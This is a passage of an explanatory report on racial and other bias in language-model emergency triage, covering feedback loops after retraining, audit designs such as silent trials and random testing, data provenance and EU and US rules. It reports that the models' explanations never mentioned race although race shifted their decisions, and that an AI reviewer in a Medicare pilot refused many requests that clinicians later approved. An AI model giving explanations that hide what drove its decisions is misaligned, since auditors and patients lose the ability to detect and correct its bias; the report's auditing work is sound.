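An accuracy check would have missed the effect of race. Wang and colleagues compared the models' levels with the nurses' and found nearly the same average error for both races. The models tended to assign less urgent levels than the nurses did, so raising the urgency corrected some answers and made others worse. Suppose the nurse gave two patients levels 2 and 3, and the model gives both a 3. If the word "Black" moves both to the more urgent level 2, the model now agrees with the nurse on the first patient but not the second, and its average error hasn't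 changed.

Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. By then, race had already affected the copies' triage levels and test orders, which looked ordinary. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The models' explanations would not have revealed the bias to an auditor, because in a rerun with two of the models, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

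Removing race before any copy of the model sees the case closes the gap by definition and leaves accuracy nearly unchanged, but other details can still stand in for race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Young and Matthews cite it as evidence that these details can bias triage even after explicit identifiers are removed.

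Nurses in several studies gave Black patients less urgent levels than equally ill White patients, so some readers will see the upward push as a useful correction. Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that care should not depend on a label and that needless urgency takes beds from others. We can't tell from their cases whether the extra urgency reached the patients whom nurses had underrated, because the only standard for comparison was the level the nurses had assigned.

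### Why the directions differ

Jarrett and colleagues found that race did no consistent harm, but the models could still have favoured Black patients, because the study looked only for changes that moved the sicker patient down. "Frequent visitor" and "Black" may have opposite effects because of what the models learned. Developers train models to avoid racial stereotypes, and far more text discusses the undertreatment of Black patients than warns against dismissing people who come to the emergency department every month. None of these experiments tested that explanation. Whether a patient's sex raises or lowers their priority depends on the complaint, because sex changes which diagnoses are likely.

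Opposite errors can cancel in an average. Suppose a model that sees only symptoms and vital signs misses 15 of every 100 critically ill patients, whether they are Black or White. Twenty of the 100 Black patients have charts that describe them as frequent visitors, and few of the White patients do. When the model also reads the charts, the word "Black" makes it catch five more of the 80 Black patients without the label, and the label makes it miss five more of the 20 who have it. The model still misses 15 of 100 in each racial group, so a comparison by race shows no difference. But among the Black patients, it misses 8 of the 20 frequent visitors and only 7 of the other 80.

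If the hospital removes race from the model's input to make it fairer, the model loses the five extra catches but still makes the five extra misses. The miss rate for Black patients rises to 20%, and the change appears to have created a racial bias that the charts' wording was already causing. The hospital should count missed patients by how their charts describe them, as well as by race and sex, and repeat the count after every fix.

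### Testing one hospital's system

A hospital can combine both tests on its own past patients. It might take the records of 500 people who needed intensive care within a day of arriving, run each unchanged record through the installed system twice, and count how often the triage level differs. It then adds a line about frequent visits to each record and compares the effect with that of an irrelevant line of similar length. If the system is steady and the line about frequent visits moves 45 of the 500 to a less urgent level and 5 to a more urgent one, that line is doing harm.

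If a system is less steady and 60 of the 500 change level on a plain rerun, about 30 should move in each direction, and chance would usually keep each count between 22 and 38. A split of 45 to 15 after the added line would still be strong evidence that the line has an effect. The test has to use the whole system, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment the size of the gap depended on how the copies of a model exchanged opinions. It should also run through the hospital's own provider. When Young and Matthews changed only the name or only the sex for Gemini, the level flipped in 18% to 19% of cases, more than when they changed both, probably because those runs went through a different service. Because results vary so much between versions, the hospital needs to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

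If old notes turn out to lower the urgency level assigned to patients who later deteriorate, withholding them is a crude remedy, because they can also contain the one fact that shows a mild symptom is dangerous. The system could instead produce one level from today's symptoms and vital signs and another with the old notes included, then show the nurse the more urgent of the two. An earlier diagnosis of heart disease could then raise the level, but a note such as "anxious, likely panic" could not lower it. More patients would be placed at level 2, and the hospital would have to measure how many of them needed to be there.

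## Watching for feedback after deployment

Once a triage system is running, its scores influence the records that will train its successor, so its errors can grow. Doctors order fewer tests for patients with low scores, so they diagnose fewer of the ill people among them. Nurses and doctors who would have spotted an ill patient may defer to the score. When the developer retrains the model on the new records, the missing diagnoses look like evidence that those patients were healthy.

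Chang, Sjoding and Wiens described this loop as a hazard in 2022, but they analysed only its first cycle, in which missing tests distort a model. The example of invented groups A and B illustrates what could happen in later cycles.

### Two more rounds with the same patients

Groups A and B each had 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were ill, but the model had learned a risk of 8% for A and 5% for B. Only A reached the hospital's 6% threshold for recommending a test. Suppose that in each round a recommendation raises testing of the ill by a tenth, and the lack of one cuts it by a fifth. The developer then retrains the model on the newest records.

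| | Ill patients found in A | Ill patients found in B | Ratio of recorded illness | Ill patients missed in both groups | AUC against the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 80 | 50 | 1.6 | 70 | 0.56 |
| After one round | 88 | 40 | 2.2 | 72 | 0.60 |
| After two rounds | 97 | 32 | 3.0 | 71 | 0.63 |

True illness stays equal in A and B throughout, but the hospital would not see the growing gap in its usual statistics, because the extra diagnoses in A offset the lost ones in B and the total hardly changes. The AUC measured against diagnoses improves, since a patient's language has become a better predictor of who gets diagnosed, while the AUC measured against true illness is still 0.50.

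A calibration check could do harm. If the hospital keeps the original model, it will still predict 5% for B while the new records show 4%. The model will then seem to overestimate the risk in B, and an analyst who corrected this would lower the scores of patients who already get too little attention.

In this example, B is below the threshold from the start, so retraining doesn't change who gets a recommendation, but it does make the mistake harder to undo. With the original model, a cautious hospital could lower its threshold to 4.5% and start recommending tests for B. After one round of retraining, the predicted risk in B is 4%, so the lower threshold would not lead to a recommendation for anyone in the group.

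### When the gap stops growing

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the hospital had set it at 4.5% from the beginning, with the same model and staff, both groups would have received recommendations. Testing would have risen by a tenth per round in each group, and after seven rounds doctors would have found 97 of the 100 ill patients in B, closing the gap between the groups.

The example also assumes that doctors make each cut from the previous round's level of testing, not from their original level. This could happen where staff change often and newcomers learn their habits with the tool already in use. If doctors instead kept testing in B a fifth below their original level, they would keep finding 40 ill patients there. If testing in A also stayed constant and kept finding 88, the ratio would stay at 2.2.

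Even if the cuts accumulate, the loop has limits. Testing in A reaches all 100 ill patients in the third round. In B, some patients look so ill that doctors will test them whatever the screen shows. If there are 20 of these, the ratio settles at 5. Retraining on the records of all the rounds together slows the process. After two rounds, the predicted risks are then 8.8% for A and 4.1% for B, instead of 9.7% and 3.2%. The example also depends on the developer labeling untested patients as healthy and on the model having some feature that distinguishes the groups.

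*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a feedback loop that levelled off, though in a simulated recommendation service, a very different setting from a hospital. The model started without bias. Each positive decision then raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, each negative decision lowered it by the same amount, and the model learned from the results. Its error grew for about 10,000 steps, then settled at about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The effect of each decision stayed the same size, much like the testing level of the doctors who stay a fifth below where they began.

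### Loops that change the illness itself

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that retraining creates no loop of this kind if new data arrive regardless of what the system decided. A model trained on deaths therefore doesn't lose cases because patients went untested. Its scores can still affect who dies. If low scores delay care in group B and more patients there die, the retrained model will predict a higher risk for B, and nurses will start to see those patients sooner. This loop corrects itself, but only after the additional deaths have occurred.

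Other models can influence care in ways that make their mistaken predictions come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death. If the clinical team withholds treatment because of the prediction and the patient dies, the prediction looks correct, even if treatment would have saved the patient. Accuracy after launch therefore can't establish that a model is safe, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) is named for this danger.

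When a risk score leads to effective extra care, a model retrained on the results can underestimate risk. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% risk of emergency admission, care managers phone them all, and only 15% are admitted. A new model trained on that year's records will put similar patients at 15%. If that is below the cutoff for a phone call, they will lose the help that kept the first group well. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this "naive model replacement" and warns that the most recent records, which developers would normally prefer, already contain the effects of the old scores. To separate those effects, developers need each patient's score, the version of the model that produced it and what staff did in response.

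### Whether staff follow wrong advice

The feedback loop is weaker if clinicians notice when the advice is wrong. The doctors who chose patients for care management corrected very little of the cost-based score's disparity, though they had the patients' records. Experiments with deliberately or accidentally wrong advice had similar results, but in other areas of medicine.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes an experiment in which clinicians chose a genetic syndrome based on a photograph of a face, then chose again after seeing a model's prediction. Correct predictions often led them to replace a wrong answer with the right one, while wrong predictions either had no significant effect or misled them. Some participants also saw which parts of the face the model had relied on. When the prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's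 scale, compared with 0.056 for those without explanations. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409, compared with 0.296. These larger shifts in confidence would be useful, but the margins of error are large.

Other results are less encouraging. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that explanations did not significantly change how closely clinicians followed a model's suggestions. It also cites a study of psychiatric medication in which explanations failed to protect users from intentionally poor advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, concludes that heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image a model relied on, do little to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Clinicians rate heatmaps as easy to understand,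 but complex heatmaps may make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer.

In triage, an explanation can only cite what is in the record. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied shows the nurse, in ordinary language, which facts influenced its recommendation. For the woman with the tight chest, it might list a normal heart rate and no heart disease among her medical problems. Both reasons sound sensible, but the second repeats the earlier doctor's mistake, and a nurse would have to doubt the chart to notice it.

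### A live trial in three emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues studied the same tool in daily use at the three American emergency departments. They compared 83,404 visits in the 180 days before each department's launch with 91,244 in the 180 days after it. The departments launched at different times, but the study had no comparison group of departments without the tool, and at each site the two periods fell in opposite halves of the year. Seasonal illness or staffing changes could therefore account for some of the results.

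The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, as more patients went to levels 4 and 5. Even so, nurses identified a larger share of the patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study. Finding more of the sickest patients with a smaller urgent group is a real improvement, unless the mix of patients changed. Critically ill patients also reached critical care over two hours sooner, according to the same report. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the tool accounted for about 16 of them after adjustment for other changes.

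For an audit of dismissed patients, it matters that chest pain became more common at the least urgent levels and that younger patients shifted towards those levels. Many of the patients with chest pain surely had nothing harmful. But the study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it couldn't detect a heart attack in someone whom both the tool and the nurse had put at level 4.

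*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined the results by group. Three of its seven authors list a post at Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a Danaher company. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Triage* (Alasmari, Almowald and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as a significant reduction in the racial and ethnic disparities that existed under nurse triage. The only detailed figures in circulation come from a marketing page, AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*. It reports that correct identification of high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. A hospital should check those numbers in the 2025 paper before relying on them.

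Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the study. Alasmari and colleagues rated its risk of bias as low, using a checklist for diagnostic tests. Ashour and colleagues rated it as serious, using a checklist for interventions without random assignment, because many other things can change between the "before" and "after" periods. The second checklist fits the design better. Still, a seasonal change could narrow the gap only if it affected Black and White patients differently, so the result is decent evidence that a model can reduce inherited bias. The gap probably narrowed in part because the tool learned from outcomes instead of copying nurses' past triage levels.

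### How much of the loop anyone has seen

Researchers have observed parts of the loop separately: doctors who test one group less, models that learn the gap, and staff who barely reduce the disparity in a model's scores. None of the studies described here followed a live triage model through several rounds of retraining, so the evidence that errors compound over time comes from simulation and mathematics. Taylor and colleagues' live study lasted 180 days per site after launch, probably too short to show an effect of retraining.

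Few people have looked for feedback, so its absence from the literature is weak reassurance. Ashour and colleagues found only one randomised trial among the 27 studies in their review, and it tested remote triage, not AI. Alamoudi and colleagues want trials that randomise whole practices, or that track outcomes over time alongside a comparison group. A hospital group that plans to install a tool at ten sites could get most of the benefit of such a trial by launching in random order, since the sites still waiting would be the comparison group.

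### A silent trial before launch

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live patients but hides its output from staff. This is the last chance to record what clinicians do without the tool. The hospital should store every score and calculate, for each group, how often doctors test patients with similar scores.

After launch, the hospital can repeat the calculation. Suppose doctors tested 30% of 1,000 patients in group B during the silent trial and 24% of the next 1,000 after launch, with no change in complaints or vital signs. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large. The same one-fifth cut drives the loop in the example, and the hospital could see it in its test orders within weeks, long before the developer retrains the model.

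Mount Sinai's comparison of nurses with its admission model came close to this design. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals over two months. The nurses predicted 64.8% of admissions and the model 70.8%, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Because admission is a doctor's decision, an auditor would want the same comparison for deaths and later diagnoses.

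### Overrides and unflagged patients

After launch, the hospital should log each time a nurse departs from the recommended level, in which direction, and for which patient. Alamoudi and colleagues also suggest that the software require staff to make a deliberate decision in high-risk borderline cases. If nurses enter a level before the recommendation appears, the log will show how often they change their minds after seeing it. Entering a level first takes a few seconds per patient.

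A low override rate isn't necessarily a problem. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, and nurses who usually disagreed did worse. Those who usually agreed may simply have been better nurses, who knew when the tool was right. It is more useful to measure how often nurses correct the model when it underrates a patient's urgency. Suppose the model assigns too low a level to 40 seriously ill patients in group A and 60 in group B, and nurses correct 16 of those in A and 9 of those in B. The correction rates are 40% and 15%, so the nurses are adding to the model's bias even if they override it equally often in both groups.

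Alamoudi and colleagues propose a review whenever the share of ill patients identified differs between groups by more than 5 percentage points. This threshold is reliable only when each group includes many ill patients. With 400 ill patients in one group and 40 in the other, chance alone will produce a gap that large almost half the time, even if the model misses 20% of ill patients in both groups on average. About 500 ill patients in each group would make such false alarms rare.

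To find ill patients whom the system did not flag, the hospital can run look-back studies. Clinicians who reread the charts should not see the scores. But the tool is also running when patients return, so doctors can miss the same illness again. In the example, doctors miss 68 ill patients in B after two rounds. If all 68 return once and doctors recognise 32% of them, the hospital will find 22 more cases, for a total of 54. It will conclude that doctors missed 22 of 54 ill patients at the first visit, or about 40%, when the true figure is 68%. The stronger the feedback loop, the more this check underestimates the miss rate.

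When software rescores the same patients over time, auditors can also test whether its earlier scores affect later ones. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a model's predictions and measuring whether its later predictions change. If raising today's prediction by δ raises a later one by βδ, then β measures the strength of the feedback. A health system could pick a random half of its patients and add one point to the scores it uses to assign them extra care. If their scores averaged 0.3 points higher than the other half's a year later, β would be 0.3. The paper reports a test of the method on part of a search engine. A health system should only add points, so that nobody loses care because of the experiment.

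### Testing patients at random

Random testing is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on somebody's suspicion, then or later. The hospital picks patients by lot from everyone with a given complaint and makes sure they get the test. Those whose doctor has already ordered it count towards the sample at no extra cost. Suppose the hospital samples 500 patients from group B and 50 of them are ill. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

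0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500) = 0.10 ± 0.026,

or about 7.4% to 12.6%. The records after two rounds show 3.2%, far outside that range, and even the original 5% is too low to be consistent with it. A second sample of 500 from A would show whether the groups differ by more than about four percentage points.

Checking the recorded rate takes far more tests for a rare illness than for a common one. If 1% of dizzy patients are having a stroke but the records show 0.4%, a sample of 500 would contain about five strokes, too few to rule out the recorded rate. Ruling it out would take a sample of about 2,000.

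The results can also help correct the next version of the model if the developer uses them properly. Suppose the hospital tests a random tenth of group B and simply adds the results to the other records. This finds only 7 of the 68 missed cases, and the recorded risk rises from 3.2% to 3.9%. The developer should instead estimate the risk from the random sample alone, or give those patients enough weight to represent the ones nobody tested.

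The main ethical advantage of this design is that the lottery only adds care. A common alternative, hiding a randomly chosen group's scores from staff, also gives clean data but denies that group the benefit of a good tool. Random tests still mean a needle, a longer visit and sometimes a false alarm for people whose doctors saw no need for a test. In the sample of 500, doctors would have found about 16 of the 50 ill patients on their own, so the lottery finds 34 more. If the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, there are also about 22 false alarms. For an illness that affects 1% of patients, the same test in a sample of the same size would give 25 false alarms for five true cases, which is much harder to justify.

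The hospital should choose patients for extra tests both from those who need an interpreter and from those who don't, since testing only the first group could make them feel singled out. Patients should know that they were chosen at random and be free to refuse. Refusals can bias the sample, especially if the people who distrust the hospital are the ones it has dismissed before, so the hospital needs to record who refuses in each group. A lottery would be indefensible for catheterization and other risky procedures.

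A hospital that gains financially from the tool has less reason to object to the cost of blood tests. Levin and colleagues estimated that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million in the 180 days after launch if most of their costs were fixed, or by $0.9 million if costs rose with every visit. Both estimates assume the tool caused a 9.6% rise in visits, which may have had other causes. If a blood test costs $50 including staff time, 500 tests cost $25,000, less than 3% of the lower estimate.

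## What data provenance checks catch and miss

Data provenance is the documented origin of data: who recorded it, when and why, and whom it leaves out. The developers made many of the choices an auditor wants to know about when they built the training table, and they may be the only people who know how they built it. An auditor can ask the supplier for the documentation before a hospital buys anything, and asking costs much less than 500 blood tests. An outside auditor sometimes has nothing else to work with.

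### Eight things to ask

The answers in this table are invented. They concern a model that predicts heart disease in patients with chest pain.

| Field | An informative answer |
|---|---|
| Who decided the label | Two of the vendor's engineers, with no clinician |
| What triggered it | A positive heart test within 30 days of the visit |
| Testing rates by group | 32% of English speakers, 15% of patients who needed an interpreter |
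| Coding of untested patients | Healthy |
| Time from first complaint to diagnosis | Median of 9 days for men and 31 for women |
| Who is absent | Patients who left before a doctor saw them |
| Notes used | Triage notes and old discharge summaries, including copied text |
| Tools in use at the time | An admission model, visible to nurses from March 2021 |

Two parties usually hold these answers. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the curators who build a dataset from the users who develop something with it. The curator of a public emergency dataset knows which patients are absent and how staff recorded race. The label often doesn't exist until a developer derives it from codes, results and dates, so it can be undocumented even when the dataset is well documented. The auditor should question both the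 curator and the developer.

It is better to ask for the program that built the label column than for a description of the column. Suppose the program writes 1 if it finds a positive heart test within 30 days and 0 otherwise. Untested patients then get a 0, just like patients who tested negative, so the column has no gaps. Whoever prepares the documentation will report, in good faith, that testing confirmed every case and that no labels are missing.

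In their 2022 paper on undertesting, Chang and colleagues cite published models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections that count untested patients as healthy. Developers do this because paying clinicians to review the charts of a large population is very expensive, and a model trained only on tested patients may apply to only a small fraction of the people who arrive. An auditor should expect the training data to count untested patients as healthy unless the supplier can show otherwise.

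### Which failures the answers reveal

In the next table, "caught" means a competent reader could identify the failure from the supplier's answers alone. "Partly caught" means the answers show that the failure is possible or present, but not how much harm it does.

| Failure | Field that would reveal it | Extra test needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost as the label | Who decided the label; what triggered it | Compare scores with measured illness in each group | Caught |
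| Untested patients coded healthy | Coding of untested patients; testing rates by group | Test a random sample, or follow untested patients' later illness | Partly caught |
| Late diagnosis | Time from first complaint to diagnosis | Look-back study on linked records | Partly caught |
| Dismissive notes | Notes used | Run the same cases with and without the wording | Partly caught |
| Feedback from an earlier model | Tools in use at the time | Compare testing rates before and after the tool's launch | Partly caught |
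| Complaint never written down | None | Ask patients what they told the nurse | Missed |
| Bias in a general language model's training text | None | Counterfactual tests | Missed |

Using cost to measure illness is the easiest failure to catch on paper, yet hospitals used the cost-based score for years, even though actuaries openly ranked such algorithms by how well they predicted cost. To see the problem, hospital staff would have had to know that equally ill patients don't always cost the same, and ask whether that was true of their own patients. An auditor should therefore ask the supplier why the chosen outcome is a good measure of illness, and for which patients it might not be.

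The demographic summary suppliers most readily provide is a count of patients in each group, which can look perfectly balanced even when the labels are badly unequal. Groups A and B each made up half of the training data and were equally ill, yet the records showed 80 ill patients in A and 50 in B.

Testing rates are more informative, but they don't prove undertesting. Suppose two hospitals each report that doctors tested 150 of 1,000 patients in group B and found 50 cases. The first hospital missed another 50 ill patients among the 850 it didn't test, while the second missed none. Their provenance records are identical, although the first hospital's labels omit half its cases. If each hospital tested 200 of its untested patients at random, the first would find about 12 cases on average and the second none. Unequal testing can also have causes other than a doctor's bias. Chang and colleagues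 mention access to care, patients' consent and tests that work less well in some groups.

The time from first complaint to diagnosis can also mislead because it covers only patients who eventually got a diagnosis. Suppose doctors recognise 80 of 100 ill patients in group A at the first visit and the other 20 a month later. In group B, they recognise 50 of 100 at the first visit and never diagnose the rest. The average delay is six days in A and zero in B, so B appears to be diagnosed faster even though half its patients are missed. The auditor needs the number of diagnoses as well as the delay, and should be suspicious of a group with few diagnoses and short delays.

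The entry about earlier tools lets the auditor identify which rows of the training data another model may have influenced. But a vendor that pools records from hundreds of hospitals may not know which of them were using an alert in a given year. Alderman and colleagues recommend documenting changes over time in medical practice and in how staff collect data. The launch of a triage tool is one such change, though a curator could easily overlook it.

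An auditor could also ask which devices produced the measurements. Alderman and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, which overestimate it in people with darker skin. A patient's reading can look safe when the true level is too low, and this error enters the model's inputs even if every label is right.

No provenance field can recover a complaint that nobody wrote down. If the woman with the narrowed artery told the nurse that her jaw hurt and the nurse entered only "tight chest, anxious", the record would look complete, and comparing missing data between groups would not reveal the omission. Such omissions are easier to investigate with an online consultation form, because it stores the patient's own words, which an auditor can compare with the clinician's summary. To investigate them at a triage desk, the hospital would have to interview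 patients soon after the visit or, with their consent, record some of the conversations.

Developers train general language models on enormous collections of text that did not come from a defined set of patients, so there are no testing rates to report and no untested patients to code. A vendor that adapts such a model to triage can document the cases it added, as Aljohani and colleagues did for the small model they retrained, but it can't trace the model's association between young women and panic disorder back to particular visits. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes sources and large collections, which wouldn't help. The auditor has to test the model's behaviour instead.

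### Software that flags dismissive notes

If a supplier used clinicians' notes, an auditor will want to know how many contain stigmatizing language. Reading them all is impractical, so researchers have tried using language models. Teenu Xavier, a nurse scientist at George Mason University, and colleagues published one such test in April 2026, and the results depended heavily on the model. The largest model correctly identified 94% of the stigmatizing text but only 47% of the neutral text. The smallest correctly identified 99.7% of the neutral text but only 2% of the stigmatizing text. All the models improved when given examples.

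Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 notes, of which 200 are stigmatizing. At those rates, the largest model would flag 188 of the stigmatizing notes and 424 harmless ones, so staff would have to read 612 notes, fewer than a third of them stigmatizing. The smallest model would flag about six notes in all and miss 196 of the 200. Neither would be much use for cleaning up a training set without human review.

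A screen this inaccurate also shrinks real differences between groups. If 20% of one group's notes and 30% of another's are stigmatizing, the largest model would flag about 61% of the first group's notes and 65% of the second's. The ten-point gap would appear as four points, and a sceptical committee might dismiss it. The hospital could correct for this by having two people read a few hundred of its own notes to estimate the model's error rates. It would need separate estimates for each group, because the model may make more mistakes with some patients' notes than with others'.

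The models' accuracy also depended on the type of note. It was 69% for emergency clinicians' notes and 56% for plan-of-care notes, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common categories. The models made mistakes most often in long, dense notes, where they mistook neutral descriptions of complex illness for judgment. If a developer deletes every note the software flags, the deleted notes would therefore tend to belong to the sickest patients. A developer who does this should check whether the patients whose notes were deleted were sicker than the others.

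Even if it worked perfectly, software that flags biased wording would miss many wrong diagnoses recorded in neutral language. A tentative note such as "anxious, likely panic" or a plain entry of "panic disorder" can lower a patient's urgency if the diagnosis is wrong. Flagging software is therefore better for choosing which notes a person should read than for certifying that a dataset is clean.

### What standards and laws require

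Several standards and laws cover the documentation of medical data or AI tools, but few address how the labels were produced. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts the data sheets that come with electronic components into a set of questions about a dataset. They include whether each record has a label and whether the information was observed directly, reported by a person, or derived from other data. These questions cover the origin of labels in general terms, but the form is voluntary and meant for every kind of dataset, so a hospital could answer "diagnosis codes from the medical record" and leave out who got tested.

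Alderman and colleagues' STANDING Together recommendations are much closer to what a triage auditor needs. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for curators and 11 for users. One covers labels, including who chose them, how they generated them, and which are at high risk of bias because they depended on someone's discretion or stood in for something else. Others cover absent groups and differences between groups in missing data or in the amount of data, such as fewer scans for one ethnic group. None of the 18 mentions testing rates at equal risk or the delay before diagnosis.

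These recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator mandates them. They carry some authority because 194 people from 25 countries voted on the first draft. But the online rounds would have removed a proposal only if 75% of voters opposed it, and they removed none. A meeting of 26 people later dropped three proposals. This process is evidence that a wide range of experts consider the questions reasonable, but it can't show that answering them makes models safer.

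Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement. Developers of high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage systems, must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must also examine the data for bias, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. Article 10 therefore covers how labels arose, though it doesn't mention untested patients. It also requires data to be as complete and error-free as possible, but a label column with no blanks can look complete even when many of its zeros are guesses.

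These duties do not yet apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems. The new deadline for uses on the Act's list, including triage, is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the December 2027 deadline is exempt unless its developer substantially modifies it afterwards, so retraining could bring it under the requirements if that counts as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

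Developers must describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation for the authorities, but a hospital may not see this information because the instructions for use it receives can be much less detailed.

The amendments also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, which previously covered only developers of high-risk systems. Orrick notes that the change creates no duty to look for bias, and that anyone relying on it must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. Synthetic data would be a poor substitute here because artificial patients generated from hospital records reproduce the gaps in those records, so they can't reveal which real patients doctors failed to test.

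The United States is moving in the other direction. Since January 2025, federally certified records software has had to disclose 31 "source attributes," often called a model card, for each predictive tool it supplies. The Federal Register (2025) notice proposing to change this rule reports that 96% of hospitals had a certified system in 2021. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including the developer, the funding source, the intended use, the use of demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. None of the 31 specifically covers who decided the label or how the developer coded untested patients, although a thorough description of the training data could include both.

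The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule in October 2026 that ends the requirement for these disclosures. Based on the publication date in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the change takes effect in the last days of December, so the requirement is still formally in force in early December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to maintain risk-management practices for these tools as a condition of certification. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and reduced that to 14 after public comments, but it did not restore the model cards.

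In the US, a 2024 rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability through the tools that support their clinical decisions. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use such characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Nearly every triage model uses age, so this duty covers most of them. But the rule does not require providers to check how a tool's training labels were produced. A score that predicted cost without using a protected characteristic would fall outside the duty to search, although the general ban would still apply to its results.

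The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software comes closer to addressing the label question. It recommends that developers explain how they established the reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, and what they did when it was missing or unclear. A developer following this advice would have to account for untested patients. However, FDA guidance does not bind developers, and it covers only software that the agency treats as a medical device. Many of the decision-support tools in hospital records fall outside that category, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out.

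### Whether anyone fills in or uses the documents

Developers often leave such documents incomplete. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, compared the documentation of 12 Epic models with the items that published reporting guidelines recommend. The typical model's documentation covered fewer than half of the applicable items. The study predates the US disclosure rule, which may have improved documentation since.

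It is harder to find out whether complete documents change decisions. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified its proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. According to Nonalgorithmic, a commentary site, ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. That is probably true, since a busy nurse has little reason to read about a model's funding. Most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters objected that the cards' real readers are the hospital committees that buy and oversee tools.

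That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the committees acted on what they read. A useful study would compare purchases by hospitals that received full answers with purchases by hospitals that received none, or count how often a committee rejected a tool because of its training label. The US rule lasted about two years, and its repeal removes the easiest opportunity for such a study. For now, the case for provenance records rests on what they can reveal in principle and on a few known failures, such as the cost label, that someone could have caught by asking a good question.

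Documentation of a tool's training data cannot show how often clinicians overrule the tool in practice, but records of its use can. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in six states, in which AI vendors review requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. Records released after a lawsuit showed that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinician review raised the approval rate to 84%. The clinicians had reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. Vendors earned part of their fee from savings on refused requests, which any provenance record should include. These were payment decisions, and the reversals show that clinicians disagreed with the AI, not that the clinicians were right.

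Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require them again with every update. The list omits several answers hospitals most need, so they should add what triggers the label, how untested patients are coded, testing rates by group and the delay before diagnosis. The contract could also require the program that built the label or, if the vendor considers that a trade secret, the right to run the model on the hospital's own past patients.

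Some vendors will answer "unknown" to several of these questions, perhaps truthfully, because they bought the data from someone else. Alderman and colleagues advise treating missing information as a limitation of the dataset, so a hospital can record it as one in its assessment instead of leaving the field blank. The hospital can also fill part of the gap by using its order records to compare testing rates by group and main complaint. If the rates differ widely between groups, a model that counts untested patients as healthy will be a poor choice to retrain on the hospital's data.
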